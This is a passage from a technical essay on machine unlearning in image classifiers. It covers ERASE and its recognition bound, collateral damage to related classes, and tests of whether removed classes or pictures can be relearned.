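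Plain ERASE has to predict the target's centre and spread from the rows of the head, two statistics of the whole training set the company stored earlier, and the spread of the removed class. ERASE-M, the second version, uses statistics the company stored for every class before any removal request.

Cai and colleagues prove a limit on how often a new classifier can recognise the class afterwards. Let π be the share of the removed class's pictures that go to a given target. Let KL be the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the moved features from the target's real ones, which is zero if the two have the same distribution. Then, for pictures sent to that target,

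Pr[the best classifier recognises the removed class] ≤ KL / (π − 1 − log π)

where log is the natural logarithm. With nine remaining classes and random targets, π is 1/9 and the denominator is 0.111 − 1 + 2.197 = 1.308. If KL is 0.1, the best classifier recognises at most 0.1/1.308, or about 7.6%, of the pictures.

Near the horses, the moved zebras are only a ninth of all zebras, so a classifier that maximizes accuracy should predict "zebra" only where the moved features are at least nine times as typical of a moved zebra as of a horse. Let r be this ratio. KL is the average of log r over the moved zebras, and it is at least as large as the average of log r − 1 + 1/r, which is never negative. Wherever the classifier predicts "zebra", r is at least 1/π (nine here), so log r − 1 + 1/r is at least π − 1 − log π. Multiplying this lower bound by the fraction of moved zebras classified as "zebra"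 gives a value that can't exceed KL, which is the formula.

More targets tighten the bound, to about 2.8% with 99 remaining classes and the same KL. But the bound weakens quickly if the features miss their target. When both groups are round clouds of the same size, KL is half the squared distance between their centres, measured in standard deviations. With nine targets, a miss of 1.62 standard deviations raises the bound to 100%, which makes it uninformative.

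The bound assumes that all classes are equally common, that the head gives every moved picture its target's label, and that the classifier aims for the best overall accuracy. The last assumption fails for someone who only wants to find zebras and doesn't mind false alarms. Their detector stays at chance only if the moved features match the real ones perfectly, however small the share π is.

In practice, probes rarely recognise the removed classes after either version. After the removal of one CIFAR-100 class, a linear probe recognised none of its pictures and still got 78.57% of the remaining classes right. Averaged over 21 settings, a linear probe recognised 0.04% of pictures from the removed classes after ERASE-M, and a small nonlinear network recognised 0.09%. After LEACE, an older method that makes the average features of classes equal, the linear probe recognised 22.83% and the nonlinear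 network 71.01%, so matching averages alone isn't enough to stop probes from recognising a removed class.

Detectors are harder to defeat. With 20 CIFAR-100 classes removed, a detector's AUC was 90.4% after ERASE and 50.4% after ERASE-M. ERASE-M's effect depends partly on reshaping the spread. When Cai and colleagues only moved the centres, a nonlinear detector's average AUC over the 21 settings rose from about 54% to 74%.

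ERASE does not harm the remaining classes as measured by the deployed head's predictions, since the head keeps every correct prediction on them. But its first step removes directions from the features of every picture, including those of horses and tigers. A head with 100 rows can use at most 100 directions, so at least 412 of the 512 in a ResNet-18 are lost. This may be a problem for customers who use the features for something else. In Cai and colleagues' tests on new faces and new object classes, the edited features kept most of their accuracy.

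ERASE doesn't change the network's weights, so the feature extractor still computes stripes and horse shape for every zebra. Anyone who has the weights can skip the edit. ESC has the same limitation because it also edits the features after a frozen extractor has produced them, whereas DAMP and the tied heads change the weights.

### What removal costs related classes

Averages over all remaining classes can hide damage to a few of them. If the damage comes from shared sub-features, it should mainly affect the classes most closely related to the removed one.

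Shin, Tapia and colleagues (2026), in *ROKA*, used gradient ascent to remove single CIFAR-10 classes from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. By the time the network had almost stopped recognizing cats, its accuracy on dogs had fallen by almost 60%, which fits the idea that removing a class also removes the features it shares with other classes. The results of removing trucks don't fit this idea. Accuracy on frogs, ships, cats, birds and deer fell by 25% to 58%, while accuracy on automobiles improved. That improvement is partly misleading, because the network had begun to label deer as automobiles. Gradient ascent can evidently change a network's predictions in ways that have little to do with what the classes look like.

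Ahmed, Ahsan and Zaheer (2026), in *Cross-Domain Generalization in Machine Unlearning via Label-Conditioned Energy Magnitude Regularization*, measured the effect of similarity more directly. Their network computes a number, called the energy, for each pair of picture and label, and predicts the label with the lowest energy. They trained it on 26 kinds of object in four styles, including photographs and sketches, then removed sketches of one kind. Accuracy on lions fell by 75% when they removed tigers, and accuracy on pliers fell by 46% when they removed scissors.

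These figures overstate the accidental damage, because the training included a term that deliberately spreads the forgetting to similar pictures. With the term switched off in the tiger experiment, accuracy on the other classes still fell from 96% to 82.8%, and the correlation between a class's similarity to tigers and its loss of accuracy was 0.63, compared with 0.76 with the term on. So some of the spread comes from the shared network. But similarity predicts the size of the spread poorly. The similarity between lions and tigers is about the same whichever one is removed, yet removing lions lowered accuracy on tigers by only 9%, even with the term on.

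Removing a class doesn't always damage the others. When Ahmed and colleagues removed each CIFAR-10 class in turn without the spreading term, the other nine kept 98.5% of their accuracy on average. Removing cats even raised the others' accuracy slightly, presumably because the network could no longer mistake dogs for cats. The network was only about 70% accurate before the removals, so it had been making many such mistakes.

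Image generators show a similar pattern. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) reports that methods that thoroughly remove horses from a generator also damage its images of donkeys and zebras, and that the damage is greater for concepts more entangled with the removed one. The method in *Machine Unlearning Under Retain–Forget Entanglement* (Cheng et al., 2026) first raises the loss on the removed data while protecting the less related remaining data, then adjusts the network to limit the damage to closely related remaining data.

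These studies all compare classes within the same network, and classes differ in many ways besides how much they share. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) varied the network and kept the data and removal methods fixed. They trained six language models on English Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove, and reserved a small group of weights for biology in each. During part of the training, biology articles could change only those weights, and the model processed a tenth of the other articles with the reserved weights switched off. This part made up 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the training steps, depending on the model.

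Three measures of how far apart biology and other articles lie in the last layer confirmed that more of this training separated them better. Wybitul and colleagues then removed biology from each model with three methods, and compared the damage at the point where the loss on biology had risen by 0.4:

| Removal method | What it does | Damage to other subjects, most separated models against the least separated |
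| --- | --- | --- |
| WGA | raises the loss on biology, mainly on words the model predicts confidently | about 4 times lower |
| RMU | pushes the middle-layer activity for biology in random directions | about 4 times lower |
| WDR | moves the weights far from where they started while training on other subjects | about 1.3 times lower |

The difference for WDR is within the margin of error. For medicine, chemistry and earth science, the subjects closest to biology, the advantage was again about fourfold with WGA. RMU showed no clear pattern and did very little damage in any model.

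This is the best evidence that sharing causes collateral damage, but the special training changed more than the amount of sharing. It also gathered biology into a small, known group of weights, which may itself make removal easier. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't change entanglement alone. They also measured removal by the loss on biology text, so the experiment shows that separated models can lose the output with less collateral damage, but it doesn't show that more of the underlying features are removed.

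### Separating classes during training

If removing a class harms the others because they share features, one could train the network so that its classes share less. Lin, Zhang and colleagues did this for image classifiers in *ERM-KTP* (2023). During training, they added a mask that ties feature channels to particular classes, so that classes share fewer channels. To remove a class, they transferred what the network had learned about the other classes to a new network and blocked the rest.

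Such a design has to be in place before anyone asks for a removal. It also works against a strength of deep networks, their ability to learn a feature once and use it for many classes. Separate copies of a feature make it possible to delete one class's copy with less harm to the others, but the remaining copies can still reveal the removed class to a probe. Suppose a network has one stripe detector for zebras and another for tigers. Deleting the zebra detector doesn't harm the recognition of tigers, but the tiger detector will still respond to pictures of zebras unless it was trained not to. A probe can then combine that response with horse shape to identify zebras, as it could before the deletion.

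### Deleted features and disguised ones

Sub-features that only the removed class used can be deleted with almost no harm to the remaining classes. DAMP targets these sub-features, and in most of its single-class tests the remaining classes lost less than a point compared with row deletion. Given enough dimensions, any method that can find the class's own directions should achieve similar results.

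ESC deletes part of the sub-features that classes share, and it does so for every class at once. On CIFAR-100, accuracy on the remaining classes fell by about five points. ERASE leaves stripes in the features of tigers and removes them only from zebras it disguises as horses. A zebra disguised as a tiger has stripes, but so do real tigers, so stripes no longer distinguish the two. The shared sub-feature remains in the network but is no longer informative about the removed class.

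UNSIR with a tied head scattered the removed class and kept the others accurate. This suggests that it broke up the combination of sub-features, but a probe score can't rule out that it removed particular sub-features instead. Telling the two apart would require testing whether the altered network still detects stripes on a tiger and on a zebra.

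## Whether what remains lets the class be relearned

A linear probe shows whether a boundary around the removed class exists. Relearning tests measure how easily the network can relearn the class, usually from few or no pictures of it. If the altered network relearns the class sooner than a retrained model given the same further training, it has a head start that training on the remaining classes doesn't provide.

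Probing and retraining can give different results. Further training can strengthen a sub-feature that the removal weakened, and recovery speed depends partly on the old head, which a probe replaces. Suppose two networks give zebras identical features, and the best competing label always scores 0. In the first, the zebra row still contributes 1 to the score of a zebra picture, but the removal lowered the row's constant to −2, so the total is −1. In the second, the row contributes nothing and the constant is −5. If each pass of training raises the zebra score by 0.25, the first network needs 4 passes to recover the label and the second needs 20, although a probe would score the same on both.

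### Relearning from five pictures

Yong and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks on five pictures of the removed class and counted the training passes until each network recognised at least 90% of that class's test pictures. POUR-D, one of the methods they tested, is meant to change the features as well as the output.

| Network | Runs that reached 90% | Passes needed | Accuracy on the remaining classes at that point (%) |
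| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retrained model | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 35.9–57.7 |
| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79.1–82.6 |
| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 76.8–78.0 |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0 |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | – | – |

SSD gives the clearest result. Its slowest run finished nine passes before the fastest retrained model. If SSD gave no head start, its three runs would have a 1 in 286 chance of finishing ahead of all ten retrained models. This assumes the runs are independent, which they may not be if they began from the same original network. Still, the result is reasonable evidence that SSD left something useful in the features or the head.

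Two of the three POUR-D runs recovered in about a third of the time the retrained models took, but the other never reached 90%. The retrained models failed about as often, so we can't say that POUR-D makes recovery more likely.

SCRUB's fast result is much less meaningful than it looks, because the network had 0% accuracy on the remaining classes and was probably giving nearly every picture the removed class's label.

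The retrained models had a milder form of the same problem. By the time they reached 90%, they mislabelled between 42% and 64% of the remaining classes' pictures. This isn't surprising, because training on five pictures with the same label doesn't penalize false alarms. If recovery also required an accuracy of, say, 70% on the remaining classes, none of the retrained models would have passed at that point, but all three SSD runs and two POUR-D runs would have. The evidence for a head start is therefore stronger than the number of passes alone suggests.

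Amnesiac never recovered the class, although the linear probe had scored higher on it than on any other altered network in the table. Evidently, a class can be separable with many labelled pictures and still be hard to relearn from five pictures. The probe doesn't predict recovery speed well either, since SSD and POUR-D had identical probe scores but different recovery times.

All these networks started from CIFAR-100 weights, which probably made the retrained models relearn faster than they would have from random weights. But since they all shared this starting point, it can't easily explain why SSD was ahead.

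### Recovery without any pictures

The random-vector test from Dehghani and colleagues assumes someone has the altered network's weights and knows which class its owner removed, but has no pictures and no copy of the original network. The test retrains only the head, so it measures what the existing features can support. But the researchers used a held-out validation set to decide when to stop training, so someone without labelled pictures might do somewhat worse.

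They combine two quantities into a relearning score. The gain is the rise in accuracy on the removed class. The other quantity, which I'll call retention, is 1 minus any fall in accuracy on the remaining classes. Then

relearning score = 2 × retention × gain / (retention + gain)

For a model retrained without airplanes, accuracy on airplanes rose from 0% to 37.9%, while accuracy on the other classes fell from 95.2% to 92.7%. The retention is 0.975 and the gain is 0.379, which gives a score of 0.55. After random labelling, the score was 0.73, which is 0.18 higher than after retraining. The score is rather generous, because with perfect retention, recovering a third of the class is enough for 0.5.

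The next table gives a ResNet-18's accuracy on the removed class, averaged over all ten CIFAR-10 classes. It compares the random-vector test with a linear probe and with the method from Ha and colleagues, which rebuilds the class's row from five pictures. The table includes two removal methods not yet described. Bad Teacher trains the network to imitate a competent teacher on the remaining classes and an incompetent one on the removed class. DELETE trains it to match the original network's probabilities with the removed class masked out.

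| Network | Before recovery (%) | Row from five pictures (%) | Random vectors (%) | Linear probe (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retrained model | 0.0 | 10.5 | 32.7 | 79.9 |
| Training on the remaining classes | 0.0 | 4.8 | 32.0 | 92.6 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.0 | 1.8 | 23.1 | 81.8 |
| SCRUB | 0.0 | 1.4 | 33.2 | 91.6 |
| Random labels | 12.8 | 41.5 | 71.6 | 89.7 |
| SalUn | 8.4 | 44.4 | 80.9 | 91.3 |
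| Bad Teacher | 1.1 | 70.9 | 96.2 | 92.4 |
| DELETE | 0.0 | 75.9 | 95.2 | 95.6 |

The probe scores about 92% both after Bad Teacher and after training on only the remaining classes. But random vectors recover 96% of the class after Bad Teacher and 32% after training on only the remaining classes, and the latter is no better than for a retrained model. SCRUB also leaves the class highly separable but no easier to recover than after retraining.

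The difference probably depends on how confidently the head classifies pictures of the removed class. The test relabels vectors that the head classifies with low confidence, so it works best when the removed class's vectors are among them. After Bad Teacher, the network gave its chosen label an average probability of only 26% on pictures of the removed class, compared with 96% on correctly classified pictures of the remaining classes. A linear probe can find a class wherever its vectors lie, because it is trained on labelled pictures.

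The information left in the removed class's own row seems to matter little in this test. The researchers took networks from which they had removed horses, replaced the row with random numbers, and repeated the recovery. The result changed by four points or less for nine of the ten removal methods, but for SCRUB it fell from 35.9% to 17.3%. A leftover row is therefore unlikely to explain the high recovery after Bad Teacher or DELETE.

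A failed recovery is weak evidence that the class is gone. Features in a ResNet-18 are never negative, but the test normally uses random vectors with both positive and negative entries. On one Bad Teacher network, these vectors recovered 98.6% of horses. Setting the negative entries to zero lowered recovery to 88.2%, and making them positive lowered it to 0.1%. The network was the same each time, so a poor choice of vectors could make a recoverable class look erased.

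### Removing individual pictures

Relearning is easier to interpret when the aim is to remove particular pictures but keep their class. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and then tried to remove the influence of 500 airplane pictures, a tenth of the class. They chose atypical airplanes, which a network is unlikely to recognise unless it trained on them. A model retrained without these pictures labelled just under half of them correctly.

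Several removal methods lowered the altered network's accuracy on the 500 removed pictures to about the same level. The researchers then trained each network further on only the remaining data. Accuracy on the removed pictures rose to nearly 100% in the networks altered with SCRUB, random labelling or Circuit Breakers (a method that pushes the removed pictures' features away from their original directions). The retrained model's accuracy on those pictures did not change with the same further training.

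Ordinary transfer can't explain this, because the retrained model was also trained on the other 4,500 airplane pictures. The altered networks must have kept something from the removed pictures themselves. The result was similar when the 500 atypical pictures came from all ten classes.

When Siddiqui and colleagues removed typical or randomly chosen airplanes instead, the effect disappeared. The retrained model already labelled nearly all of those correctly, so relearning had almost nothing to restore. A network can label typical pictures using shared features alone, so only unusual pictures can be used to test whether it has kept a trace of its training on them.

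Removing a whole class takes away most of these advantages. The remaining data has no pictures with the removed label, so further training on it does not directly teach the network to use that label again. To bring the label back, a researcher normally has to supply labelled pictures or, as in the random-vector test, invent examples for it. Training on these examples then teaches the class as well as testing for what is left of it. The test pictures also include many typical members of the class, which a retrained model can learn to recognise from shared features. Both networks are therefore likely to reach a high final accuracy.

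In the study of individual pictures, networks that resisted relearning had generally moved further from their original weights, which may explain why some removals are easy to reverse. SCRUB, random labelling and Circuit Breakers changed the weights little, while methods that also shrink the weights changed them more and made networks more resistant. Siddiqui and colleagues then increased the distance deliberately in two ways. They added random noise to every weight and trained the network on the remaining data to repair it, or they rewarded distance from the original weights during training. Both made the network much more resistant.

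This experiment is better evidence than the correlation alone, but the most resistant networks also had the lowest test accuracy, so some of the resistance may come from general damage. Distance from the original weights is also a poor measure of what a network detects.

### Retained features or ordinary transfer

Fast relearning could come from features specific to the removed class or from features it shares with the remaining classes. The retrained model's result shows how much the shared features can explain, which varies a lot between classes. In Dehghani and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10, random vectors recovered 80.4% of automobiles and 70.7% of deer after random labelling, but 12.2% of automobiles and 54.1% of deer from the retrained models. The excess relearning score was 0.58 for automobiles and 0.07 for deer. Shared features could therefore explain most of the recovery of deer but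 little of the recovery of automobiles, even though the two classes had similar recovery rates after random labelling.

Automobiles were surprisingly the hardest class to recover from the retrained model, even though the remaining classes included trucks, which share many of their parts. Dogs and trucks, which also have a close relative in the data set, were the next hardest. This may be because the retrained model confidently labels an automobile as a truck, which puts it outside the uncertain region that the test relabels. Cats don't fit this pattern well, since the test recovered 40.9% of them even though dogs remained. A class that shares features with others may be easy for a probe to find but hard to recover without pictures.

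Transfer also depends on the network and the data. Dehghani and colleagues ran the test on ViT-B/16 transformers retrained without one Tiny-ImageNet class and recovered 84.6% of that class on average, more than twice as much as from retrained ResNet-18s. On CIFAR-10, they recovered less from the transformers than from the ResNet-18s, about 12% compared with 33%. The retrained transformers' high accuracy suggests that they started from pretrained weights, which may already have included features learned from the removed Tiny-ImageNet class. Recovery on Tiny-ImageNet after unlearning with Bad Teacher was 98.8%, only 14 points higher than after retraining. The original transformers recognised 88.0% of the class, so the new head was probably assigning the removed label too often.

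Even the comparison with retraining depends on the summary statistic. Dehghani and colleagues emphasise the largest excess over retraining in any one class, because they want to find the worst case. For ResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet, that figure is positive for all ten removal methods. But on average the test recovered 39.4% of the class from the retrained models, and only random labelling and Bad Teacher exceeded that. On CIFAR-10, seven of the ten methods average at least 24 points above retraining. I think the CIFAR-10 results are good evidence of a real head start, while the Tiny-ImageNet results mostly show that some classes are easier to recover than others.

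An excess over retraining still doesn't prove that the network kept its original features for the class. The altered network trained on pictures of the removed class both when it learned the class and during the removal. Bad Teacher gives all of those pictures the same kind of uncertain output, and in the example Dehghani and colleagues plotted, the pictures' features formed a compact group. The removal may therefore have created some of the structure found with the random vectors.

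Applying Bad Teacher to a model retrained without the class would test this, because that model would see the class's pictures only during the removal and never with their true label. If random vectors then recovered nearly all of the class, the removal alone could explain the result. If they recovered much less, most of the head start would have to come from the original training.
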